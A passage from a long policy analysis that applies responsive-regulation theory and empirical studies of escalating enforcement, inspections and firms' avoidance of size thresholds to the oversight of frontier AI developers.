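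The pyramid starts with persuasion partly because people accept coercion more readily from a regulator that has already tried talking. Braithwaite also thinks that when persuasion and threats both fail, the most common reason may be incompetence. If a plant's manager lacks the engineering knowledge to run it safely, fines won't fix that. The regulator should have the manager removed, and if the whole management is incompetent, the company should lose its licence.

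Braithwaite's presumption in favour of starting with dialogue is less lenient than it sounds, because it concerns how to respond to a breach and does not settle what duties the operator should already have had. A nuclear plant, for example, needs a licence before it opens, so its operator is already under heavy oversight when the dialogue begins. An AI regulator could accept the presumption and still require developers to get permission before releasing a dangerous model. If a breach came to light, the regulator could suspend the model while the two sides talked. That is a stronger first response than Braithwaite would normally choose, but it keeps the dialogue and removes the danger of waiting for it to fail.

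Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, are readier to skip layers, and think that a potentially catastrophic risk may justify going straight to the upper ones. Their broader complaint is that a regulator needs to respond to much more than whether a firm complied. It should also consider:

- the firm's attitudes and culture
- the institutions around the regulator
- how different regulatory tools affect one another
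- whether the regime is achieving its aims
- how all of these change over time

One example is a British government department whose inflexible use of staff and resources made it harder to adjust its inspections. An AI regulator could have the same trouble if it trained its staff to check compute records and the danger then moved to something compute does not measure.

Defenders of the older theory can answer that it always included more than a ladder of penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite describe responsiveness as an attitude, and expect the best strategy to vary with context and history. In a later summary, Braithwaite treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the enforcement pyramid. He also adds a pyramid of supports, which builds on what firms do well, and a pyramid of networked escalation for poor countries that struggle to confront powerful corporations.

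Scholz's game suggests a more awkward objection to Baldwin and Black. Tit for tat works partly because it is simple enough for a firm to recognise. A regulator that adjusts to five things at once, as they propose, may be hard to predict, which gives firms less reason to cooperate. Regulators could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which dangers will trigger an immediate jump up the pyramid.

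Escalation could also backfire where citizens do not see a law as legitimate. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (2019) examines whether they support the law's content, accept the legislature's authority and agree with the law about who is guilty. Compute thresholds are vulnerable to this backlash because a developer may see a penalty based on an arbitrary round number as unjust, even if it accepts that dangerous models need oversight.

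### Why good conduct does not settle the level of oversight

Under tit for tat, a regulator responds to what a firm did in the last round, so a well-behaved developer with a dangerous model gets flexible treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to move back down both pyramids when an industry performs well. That makes sense for penalties, but not for duties that depend on what a model can do. In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) apply their framework to regulators that allocate attention by risk. This is closer to what AI oversight needs, though a regulator still has to measure the risk.

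Capability does affect the enforcement game, because a more capable model may earn more, giving its developer more to gain by releasing it early without the required safeguards. Suppose that evading once now saves the firm $3 million instead of $1 million. Losing $2 million in the next round can no longer deter it, however much it cares about the future. With *w* at 0.8, the loss has to be more than 3 ÷ 0.8, or $3.75 million. Sanctions therefore need to grow with the temptation to evade. This calculation helps a regulator decide how severe the pyramid's top sanctions should be, but it does not show how much testing or inspection a model needs if its developer never evades.

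*The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (Lobel, 2025) classifies the tools of AI governance from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial. This classification resembles the pyramid of strategies more than the pyramid of sanctions, because it deals with ways of governing a whole field rather than penalties for one firm. It also includes building skills, market competition and infrastructure, which go well beyond enforcement. A legislature could use such a scheme to choose its tools, but would still need some measure of capability to decide which models should face the harder ones.

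### The EU AI Office and California

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Its powers only roughly fit the enforcement pyramid.

| Power | What it allows | Nearest layer in Ayres and Braithwaite's example |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Ask the developer for documents and answers | Persuasion, with a penalty for misleading answers |
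| Evaluation | Obtain access to the model and test it | None, since this is inspection rather than a sanction |
| Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk | A warning letter, but with legal force |
| Withdrawal | Restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled | Suspension or loss of a licence |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalty |

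Fines can come at several points in the sequence. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's main rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a corrective measure. Even a misleading answer to a request for documents can therefore lead to a large fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Act also allows for persuasion. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it asks for corrective measures, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding, which is close to enforced self-regulation.

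The Act separates capability from conduct better than tit for tat does. The Office may evaluate a model because the developer's answers were inadequate, which is a response to conduct. It may also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer has answered every question.

The Office's first steps, questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, have been near the bottom of the pyramid. Going further will depend on technical staff, and the Office has 36 people for evaluations. That is generous by the standards of older regulators. Scholz cites figures from the early 1980s that gave the US workplace-safety agency one inspector for every 1,515 sites and California's dairy inspectorate one for every 63. But a frontier model takes far longer to test than a dairy takes to inspect, and the developer may release another model before the evaluators finish. Responsive regulation saves money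 on punishment because most firms comply before the regulator has to impose any. It saves much less on testing, because the regulator has to find out what a model can do even when the developer cooperates.

California began much higher up the pyramid. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). A civil penalty is only the third of the six layers in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, but California does not license AI developers, so a lawsuit is close to the strongest measure it has. According to Pho, SB 53 did not cover the incident. The state therefore could not use that law's lighter measures first, which may explain why it began with a lawsuit.

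Ayres and Braithwaite think that one well-publicised case against a powerful company can make a whole industry take a regulator more seriously. They also warn that an agency that rarely uses its strongest powers risks losing in court the first time it tries. California has chosen to act against a company that can afford to contest the case.

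## Tests of escalating enforcement in surveys, experiments and inspection records

Few researchers tried to test responsive regulation as a whole until the late 2000s. In some early tests, researchers asked firms about their dealings with a regulator or followed inspectors at work.

### What firms see and what inspectors do

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, studied the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They sent a survey to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, including 273 that the ACCC had acted against in the previous seven years, and 999 replied. They measured how firms perceived the agency's moves and countermoves during an investigation, and compared the answers with two versions of responsive regulation theory: tit for tat, and restorative justice, which relies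 on dialogue and repairing the harm.

Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. Restorative treatment had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

In a later analysis of the same survey, Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 respondents by their opinion of the ACCC. The largest group, 415 firms, thought it threatening and inflexible, and 312 did not find it much of a threat. Only 171, or 19 per cent, saw it as both strong and fair, the combination that a regulator should aim for under responsive regulation theory. These firms had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better, as the theory predicts. But the survey recorded opinions and compliance at the same time, so firms that already complied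 well may have thought better of the agency for that reason. The answers were also self-reported, mostly by senior staff. Parker and Nielsen think that a firm's resources and management style probably matter more than its view of the regulator.

The ACCC may have been an unusual case. Its chairman until 2003, Allan Fels, publicised enforcement actions aggressively, and business lawyers complained that it sued over minor breaches that it could have discussed instead. But *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) also found a gap between the enforcement pyramid and how Australia's securities regulator used civil penalties.

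The Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority is a fairer test in one respect, because it had officially adopted responsive regulation. For *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* ("That's just how fish smells"; Mascini and van Wijk, 2008), van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. Eight of the inspectors thought most businesses were bad, four thought most were good, and three thought the two were about equally common. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors from two teams proposed 11 different responses to the same fictional case, ranging from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team imposed a fine in 86 per cent of cases and the other in 26 per cent.

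The same two teams also differed in the field. At a summer festival, one issued many fines while the other mostly gave advice. They disagreed about whether restaurants could keep Peking duck out of the fridge, and one restaurant owner greeted an inspector by asking which team they came from. Inspectors also could not always act as they thought best. Some held back from fining because they expected the office that processed fines to reject the case, and others felt obliged to fine although they thought it would backfire.

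Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, add that businesses tended to see more coercion than the inspectors intended. This is a problem for tit for tat because in Scholz's enforcement game each side knows what the other has done. A restaurant owner who mistakes advice for a threat is responding to something the inspector did not do. The Dutch research does not show how much this misunderstanding harmed food safety.

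### Why firms comply when fines are low

Economists began studying escalating enforcement because of a puzzle in American pollution control. *Regulatory dealing* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it found, and how the expected penalty for firms it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms complied a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered a solution in 1988.

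Harrington's model puts firms into two groups. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes the groups as differing in the chance of inspection and the size of the fine. A firm caught in a violation while in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and it can return by complying.

Suppose that complying costs a firm $100,000 a year. The agency inspects a tenth of the lenient group each year and does not fine first offences. It inspects half of the strict group, fines violators there, and releases any firm that passes. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Consider a firm that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. Let *C*<sub>L</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub> be its total future costs, in thousands of dollars, when it starts in each group:

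*C*<sub>L</sub> = 0.9 × (0.1*C*<sub>S</sub> + 0.9*C*<sub>L</sub>)

*C*<sub>S</sub> = 100 + 0.9 × (0.5*C*<sub>L</sub> + 0.5*C*<sub>S</sub>)

The solution is about $141,000 for a firm starting in the lenient group and $297,000 for one starting in the strict group. A firm that never complies stays in the strict group, and its fines are worth ten times the expected fine for one year. A firm in the strict group therefore does better to comply if the expected fine is above $29,700 a year. If the agency ignored firms' records, the expected fine would have to exceed $100,000. The firm complies partly to get out of the strict group, which makes a small fine more effective. Harrington called this effect "enforcement leverage".

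In this example the agency never collects a fine, because the firm violates only where first offences are free. But the firm spends a sixth of its time in the strict group, so it complies only a sixth of the time. If the agency made release harder, so that only one clean inspection in ten led to it, the firm would comply two-thirds of the time. The expected fine would then have to rise to about $81,000, because complying would give the firm a much smaller chance of leaving the strict group.

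Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory experiment, moving participants between two inspection groups. Participants responded to the incentives, but their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. A simple model of bounded rationality, in which people do not calculate perfectly, explains the difference.

*Regulatory dealing* suggests an alternative to Harrington's explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, doubt that Norway has a paradox to explain. Inspectors there visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators, and serious violations still seemed rare. But firms faced a credible threat of punishment for serious violations, and minor ones, which the authorities treated leniently, were common, so firms may have been responding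 to ordinary deterrence.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Without those assumptions, leverage may or may not work, and only evidence from real firms can show how much it achieves.

### High-priority violators under the Clean Air Act

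*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides evidence on escalating enforcement from American air pollution regulation. The EPA classifies plants as compliant, regular violators or high-priority violators. A plant enters the high-priority category for a serious or repeated violation. It then faces deadlines, higher fines and more inspections, and it can leave only after resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

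In 2011, somebody at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high-priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release, of a kind it had had before, and the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery eventually made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

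The data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8 per cent of compliant plants, 23 per cent of regular violators and 40 per cent of high-priority violators. Average fines rose more steeply across these categories, from $40 to $610 to $8,050. These differences do not prove that escalation works, since plants in the top category also had more violations. The system also covered every plant, so there was no group exempt from escalation to use as a comparison.

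Blundell and colleagues instead modelled the plant's decision. Each quarter the regulator decides whether to inspect, receives some information about the plant's pollution, and may record a violation, issue a fine or change the plant's category. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now and improves the plant's chances of returning to compliance over the next two quarters, though it can fail. Among high-priority violators that invested, 49 per cent were back in compliance a quarter later, 26 per cent had become regular violators, and 25 per cent were still high-priority violators.

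The model assumes that a plant minimises its costs over time and correctly expects how the regulator will treat it. Blundell and colleagues estimate regulators' behaviour directly from the data, so they don't have to assume what the EPA wants. They then look for the costs that would make plants invest as often as they did. In the simplest version, where all plants have the same costs, an investment is as costly to a plant as $480,000 in fines, and each quarter it spends as a high-priority violator is as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of the fines themselves. The label may hurt a plant's reputation. For part of the period, the EPA kept a "watch list" of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and reporters obtained and published it.

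These figures give a rough idea of why the top category matters. A regular violator paying $610 a quarter would take almost 200 years to spend $480,000 on fines. For a high-priority violator, fines and the label together cost about $19,000 a quarter, which adds up to $480,000 in a little over six years.

Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system in which penalties do not depend on a plant's record. Every violator in the same region and industry, with the same potential for harm, pays the same fine, and the high-priority label costs nothing in itself. If total fines stay the same, pollution damage rises by 164 per cent. Keeping pollution damage at its original level would require 519 per cent more in fines. The 2019 version of their working paper, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, gives more detail:

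| | Existing system | Flat fines, same total | Flat fines, same pollution | Double fines for high-priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority violators | 1.3% of plants | 30.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Plants inspected each quarter | 9.3% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Average fine per plant per quarter | $300 | $300 | $1,900 | $350 |
| Pollution damage per plant per quarter | $1.51m | $3.97m | $1.51m | $1.47m |

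Under flat fines with the same total, the share of plants investing in a given quarter falls only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.47 per cent. But the plants with the highest costs no longer have enough reason to invest, so they remain high-priority violators and keep polluting. Doubling the top fines achieves little more than the existing system does.

The size of the effect depends on how much plants' costs differ. In the version of the model where all plants have the same costs, flat fines raise damage from $1.54 million to only $1.87 million, an increase not much larger than the second figure's standard error of $260,000. The version with varied costs is more believable because it comes much closer to matching how often plants invested repeatedly. It is also relevant to Raymond's objection. When the regulator can't see each plant's costs, escalation may be worth more because plants with low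 costs can invest early while the others wait until penalties rise.

All these results come from simulations. Most of the observations lack detailed pollution data. The model also keeps inspection rules fixed, although an agency that gave up escalating fines might well inspect differently. The simulation removes the stigma of the label along with the higher fines, so it cannot isolate the effect of the fines.

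### Extra inspections in India

A randomised experiment can show the effect of an inspection without a model of why the regulator chose the plant. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. J-PAL's research summary of the same title gives the sample as 960 industrial plants. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for the treatment group and assigned the extra visits at random.

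Compliance rose only slightly. This could mean that inspections do little, or that random visits went to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they examined with a model based on the experiment. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

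That is the value of inspectors' discretion, and it is large even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would cut emissions further. But the threefold figure comes from the model, because the experiment did not compare the two kinds of visit directly.

Random visits worked better in the United States, where *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that randomly assigned workplace-safety inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 per cent over the next five years. Using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at inspected sites at no extra cost. With the right data, an agency can therefore choose good targets without relying on inspectors' instincts.

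### Warnings and self-audits in Norway

Norway's environmental agency provided a test of an approach much like the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. It normally sent violators a warning letter with a deadline, and used sanctions only if they did not respond properly. In 2007 it began checking importers of goods such as toys and electronics for hazardous substances, which it had barely done before. It had little idea which of the 1,975 firms were breaking the rules, so it chose which ones to inspect at random within groups based on size, type and likely harm.

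Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed the 534 audits that followed. In 114 of them an official visited the firm and filled in a form, and in the other 420 the firm filled in the same form itself and posted it. Officials' visits revealed violations at 54 per cent of firms, but self-audits revealed them at only 30 per cent. Because the firms to be visited were chosen at random, the gap suggests that many self-auditing firms left violations out, either dishonestly or because they did not know the rules.

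Audits also improved firms' later compliance. Among firms not audited the year before, 41 per cent were in violation, compared with 26 per cent of those that had been. The improvement was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Firms may have feared a second audit, or the first may have taught them what the law required.

The agency had also sent some firms, again chosen at random, a letter announcing that audits would become much more frequent. The letter had no detectable effect. Violations turned up at 41 per cent of the firms that got it and 33 per cent of those that did not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

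Telle thinks the warnings may explain why audits improved compliance and the letter did not. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to comply before an inspection, and may even prefer not to learn the rules, but it cooperates once caught. Tit for tat has the same weakness. The evidence is indirect, since the firms may not have read or believed the letter. The study was also small and covered only one set of rules, and officials did not record how serious each violation was.

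### Where the studies disagree

The surveys find that regulators rarely escalate in the way the theory describes, while Blundell and colleagues credit escalation with preventing more than half of the pollution damage that flat fines would allow. The findings differ partly because the studies define escalation differently. Nielsen and Parker looked for a regulator that responds to each move a firm makes during an investigation. The EPA's cruder system has two categories of violator, mostly written criteria for the higher one, and a clear condition for leaving it. Some of the criteria leave room for judgement, but a plant manager can know that the plant is in the higher category, and how to leave it, without guessing what an inspector is thinking.

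The studies also measure different outcomes. Blundell and colleagues estimate pollution, whereas the Australian survey asked about attitudes and reported behaviour. Nielsen and Parker did find a little evidence that tit for tat affected behaviour, which is at least consistent with the American result.

Another apparent conflict, between the Indian and Dutch studies, comes from different uses of discretion. Discretion made inspections more effective in Gujarat, where the regulator used it to decide where to inspect, but produced arbitrary treatment in the Netherlands, where inspectors used it to decide how to respond to what they found. A regulator could keep the first kind of discretion and limit the second by letting inspectors choose their targets and publishing the consequences of each kind of violation. EPA policy already partly does this by requiring similar penalties for similar violators.

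A better test would randomly assign violators to escalating or flat penalties, then measure both their pollution and what they thought the regulator was doing. None of these experiments did that. As a second-best comparison, researchers could look at plants that would have qualified as high-priority violators before the EPA narrowed the criteria in 2014. But the agency dropped its watch list at the same time, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the high-priority category from the effect of publicity.

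### Many similar firms and limited harms

Each of these regulators oversaw hundreds or thousands of broadly similar firms, and an agency with that many can learn from experience which ones need attention and how they respond to fines. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator would learn very little even from randomised inspections. AI models also change faster than refineries. A plant that installs a filter benefits for years, but a developer that fixes one model's safeguards may soon release another model with different abilities.

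The harms also differ. Air pollution kills people, but one plant's emissions do their damage gradually, so a regulator that gets the plant to invest in pollution controls next quarter still prevents most of it. The EPA can therefore go easy on first violations and save heavy penalties for plants that do not fix them. Blundell and colleagues estimate the effect of this leniency by simulating fines equal to the damage each plant does. In the simulation, the share of plants that are regular violators falls from 3.4 to 1.6 per cent, but average fines are 182 times as high. Such leniency would not suit an AI regulator if a developer's first violation could be catastrophic.

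Telle's finding about self-audits probably applies better to AI, because it does not depend on having many firms or small harms. An AI developer that tests its own model has much the same reasons to miss or omit a problem as an importer filling in a form. But Norwegian officials at least knew which substances to look for, while an outside evaluator may not know what a new model can do.

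## How companies and banks behave near financial size thresholds

Inspections and fines apply to firms that a rule already covers, but a firm can also avoid being covered. Economists can study how firms do this because financial regulators have set size thresholds for so many companies, banks and mergers.

Some firms near a threshold actually shrink. A bank, for instance, may make fewer loans. Others change only the figure the regulator checks, perhaps by closing a position in December and reopening it in January. Sometimes no firm changes size, but the conduct that worried the regulator moves into firms or transactions too small for the rule to cover. These responses differ a good deal in the damage they do. Real shrinkage may even reduce total harm, as Kaplow showed, but lowering a figure for one day removes the oversight without reducing the activity.

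### How many companies stay below the disclosure lines

US public companies face heavier disclosure and audit rules as their public float grows. The float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, officers or large shareholders. The best-known threshold, $75 million, goes back to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires managers to report on the company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to vouch for those controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission let companies below $75 million delay compliance. After more postponements, Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor requirement in 2010.

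Iliev (2010) collected the floats of 301 companies by hand to compare those above and below the Section 404 threshold in 2004. According to Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, Iliev found that Section 404 had lowered companies' value, and noted in passing that some companies seemed to bunch below the threshold. This bunching was a problem for the comparison because companies that choose to stay below the threshold differ from those that don't. Iliev therefore used each company's float from 2002, before companies had a reason to manage it.

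Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, used this bunching as their evidence. They found it just below three float thresholds, but not in years when a threshold did not apply or at float values with no legal meaning. Their 2022 draft estimates the largest amount by which a company would hold down its float to stay below each threshold. At that amount, the company is indifferent between staying below the threshold and crossing it.

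| Line | What crossing it brings | Years studied | Float this company would have had | Cut needed to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25m | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | $27m | 7% |
| $75m | Section 404 and earlier filing deadlines | 2003–2007 | $95m | 21% |
| $700m | End of lighter rules for newly listed companies | 2012–2018 | $838m | 16% |

Ewens and colleagues estimate the cost of a rule from how far companies hold down their float to avoid it, using the same reasoning as the notch model. A company that holds down its float has to borrow instead, and too much debt is expensive. For the company that holds down its float the most, the loss from borrowing too much equals the cost of the rule. In the published article, they estimate this cost at 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median US public company, they estimate that the three sets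 of rules together cost 4.3 per cent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 per cent depending on how one extrapolates from companies near the thresholds. All these figures are net of the company's own gains from better disclosure and exclude the benefits to everyone else.

The table gives the farthest that any company would retreat, and typical behaviour is much less dramatic. Dharmapala gathered about 161,000 yearly float figures from company filings and sorted those near $75 million into bands $1 million wide. Without the rule, about 1,334 of the figures for 2003 to 2015 should have fallen between $66 million and $75 million, or 148 in each band. The actual number was 257 higher. That surplus would fill about 1.7 more bands, so companies near the line had cut their floats by an average of

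257 ÷ 148 ≈ 1.7, or $1.7 million,

which is a little over 2 per cent. If every company within $20 million of the line had retreated, the surplus would have filled something like 20 bands. The two studies cover different years and different sets of companies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most companies with something to gain from staying small did not bother.

Companies that kept their size below the $75 million threshold often left a margin. The bunching was greater between $69 million and $71 million than immediately below the threshold, probably because a company cannot control its share price on the day its size is measured. An investigator who looked only at figures just under $75 million would have missed many of these companies.

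Dharmapala is more sceptical still in a later version of the study, *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, which finds that bunching was concentrated in 2003 to 2009 and had virtually disappeared by 2010 to 2015. A narrower gap between the two tiers may help explain why bunching faded even though Congress had just made the exemption permanent, and so more valuable. From 2007 small companies had to report on their own controls too, so crossing the threshold added fewer obligations than it once had. Ewens and colleagues also estimate that the total cost of these rules fell steadily relative to profits after 2005.

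A deeper disagreement is whether a small pile-up means that the rule is cheap to obey or that staying below the line is expensive. In 2016 Dharmapala put the net cost of the auditor's part of Section 404 at $4 million to $6 million for a company near the line, using extra assumptions about the cost of managing a float. In the later version, Dharmapala points out that nobody can observe the cost of managing a float, so the pile-up alone cannot show what the rule costs. Ewens and colleagues get a figure only by borrowing an estimate of the cost of excess debt from other research. Their results hold up under an alternative estimate, but some such assumption is unavoidable.

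Banks also bunch near asset thresholds. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) studies the thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The regulatory costs it infers from banks' behaviour are substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Firms hoping for relief have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and they may not know the true cost. When 46 companies with floats of around $75 million estimated what earlier filing deadlines would cost them, their estimates ranged from $12,500 to $5 million. Legislators setting AI thresholds will get most of their cost estimates from developers and should probably discount them in the same way.

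Companies also tend to avoid thresholds only temporarily. Most of those in the float data stayed below a threshold for only a few years, because they wanted to grow. "You're going to cross that threshold eventually," Ewens told Columbia Business School. A delay of a few years does limited harm when the duty is an audit of a small company's accounts, but in AI it would cover several generations of models.

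### Real shrinkage

Researchers still dispute whether companies near $75 million gave up any actual business. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, think that some did. In a 2008 draft, they examined 1,291 small companies between June 2003 and December 2005, and a larger set from before the law. They used companies that had already crossed the line as the comparison group, because those companies had almost no way to return to the lower tier. Until December 2005, returning required a company to keep both its float and its revenue below $25 million for two consecutive years.

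Companies still under the $75 million threshold became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under it a year later, compared with that group and with the years before the law. Those with floats of at least $45 million, which had the most reason to worry about crossing it, cut investment by 3.3 per cent of their total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4 per cent.

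Ewens and colleagues agree that companies paid out cash, which lowered the float, but disagree about investment. They compared companies just below each line with those just above it, in years with and without the rule, and found no significant change in investment, total assets or profitability. Companies borrowed to replace the cash they paid out. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) also presents evidence that the $75 million line led small companies to favour debt over issuing shares.

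The studies may conflict partly because they define "near the line" differently. Gao and colleagues found cutbacks in a group that includes companies with floats of $45 million, while Ewens and colleagues looked only at a narrow window around $75 million. Dharmapala's preliminary results lean towards Gao and colleagues, since companies that repeatedly reported floats just under the line had more debt and invested less. The move to debt is therefore well supported, but the loss of investment remains uncertain. Even if operations did not change, shareholders were left with a company that carried more debt and had no auditor checking its controls.

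Real shrinkage is easier to see in banks, because the regulator measures their total assets, most of which are loans. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy institute, lists the main American thresholds. When a bank reaches $10 billion in assets, it comes under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the fees it earns from debit cards are capped. Systemic-risk rules originally began at $50 billion, and later at $100 billion and $250 billion.

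Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti studied the first of these in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*. After the new rules were announced, banks approaching the $10 billion threshold grew more slowly, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. As they crossed it, they grew faster by buying other banks. This fits the notch model, in which firms avoid the range just above a threshold. Supervisors may therefore see a bank stay below a threshold for some time and then enter the upper tier much larger, with another bank's loans and systems to absorb.

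*Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth* (Vijayaraghavan and Wu, 2021) found that banks also slowed their growth near a much lower threshold, $500 million in assets, to avoid the audit required above it. Banks that paid more for their debt slowed less. An audit can reassure lenders, so a bank with expensive debt may have more to gain from one. Firms are less inclined to avoid an upper tier when it offers something they want.

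European banks reacted to the new supervision before it began. In December 2012, the authorities announced that the European Central Bank (ECB) would take over the supervision of larger banks within a year, with the main threshold at €30 billion in assets. In *Seeking My Supervisor*, Ben-David, Cerulli and colleagues (2018) found that banks near the threshold responded by cutting credit to shrink their assets. In *The Burden of Bank Supervision*, three of the same researchers (Cerulli, Fiordelisi and Marques-Ibanez, 2021) attribute the cuts to banks' expectation of a heavier supervisory burden. They stress that borrowers suffered, because these banks reduced their lending significantly compared with a control group.

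The prospect of a stricter supervisor was enough to cause this response, since the ECB was not yet in charge and its capital rules and fines did not yet apply. An AI law with a long delay between passage and enforcement would give developers the same opportunity to plan around it, though a few would no doubt use the time to prepare to comply.

### Changed timing and accounting

For regulatory purposes, a company's float counts only on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. This gives managers a reason to want a low share price on that day alone.

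Gao and colleagues classed press releases as good or bad news in a small final sample of 175 company-quarters. After the law, the share of bad news in exempt companies' second quarters was 29 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison group. Second-quarter earnings were also a little less likely to beat the previous year's, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. Profits then rebounded more than usual in the third quarter. Ewens and colleagues doubt that most companies could use earnings this way, because they usually announce second-quarter results after the quarter has ended, too late to affect the price. Gao and colleagues reply that share prices tend to move before earnings come out. The two teams agree about the news itself, as Ewens and colleagues also found more bad news in the second quarter, using a commercial news database, and no such effect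 in the third.

In *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, Nondorf, Singer and You found that companies near the threshold temporarily lost market value in the quarter used to determine whether they had to comply, while comparison companies gained. Companies were more likely to avoid the threshold if they had a powerful chief executive, and less likely if monitoring was strong. Managers may therefore have been protecting themselves from scrutiny rather than saving shareholders the cost of an audit. But when Dharmapala excluded companies with especially entrenched insiders, the remaining companies still clustered just below the threshold, so self-protection is at most part of the explanation.

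The most important case of timing involves the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores each one on how much damage its failure could do. A bank with a high enough score becomes a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must fund itself with extra capital to absorb losses. The score combines fourteen indicators, and higher scores put a bank into higher "buckets" with larger capital requirements (ECB, 2023). The score uses year-end data.

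The scores are also relative, so when one bank lowers its score, the scores of the others rise. Suppose ten banks each have 100 units of some activity, or 10 per cent of the total. If one cuts back to 80 in the last week of December, the total falls to 980. Its share drops to 8.2 per cent, and the share of each other bank rises to 10.2 per cent with no change in its own activity. Naylor et al. (2024) warn that window dressing by a few banks can lead the Committee to misidentify G-SIBs and put capital in the wrong places.

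*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn and colleagues, 2022) shows that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end and end up with lower capital requirements. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) found that banks in the European Union shrank their balance sheets enough to reduce their capital surcharges or to get off the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). They did this mostly through derivatives and dealings with other financial firms, which a bank can cut and rebuild far faster than a mortgage portfolio.

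Some activity falls in late December for seasonal reasons, so a dip alone is weak evidence that banks are trying to lower their scores. But Behn and colleagues found larger dips at banks with more to gain from a lower score, which suggests that the score is part of the cause. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, working for the Basel Committee with data on more banks than earlier researchers had, conclude that attempts to lower capital requirements are a significant cause of the year-end contraction. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports the Committee's estimate that these attempts account for about half of it. While the contraction lasts, other firms find it harder to get the services that the banks have withdrawn, which may disturb markets.

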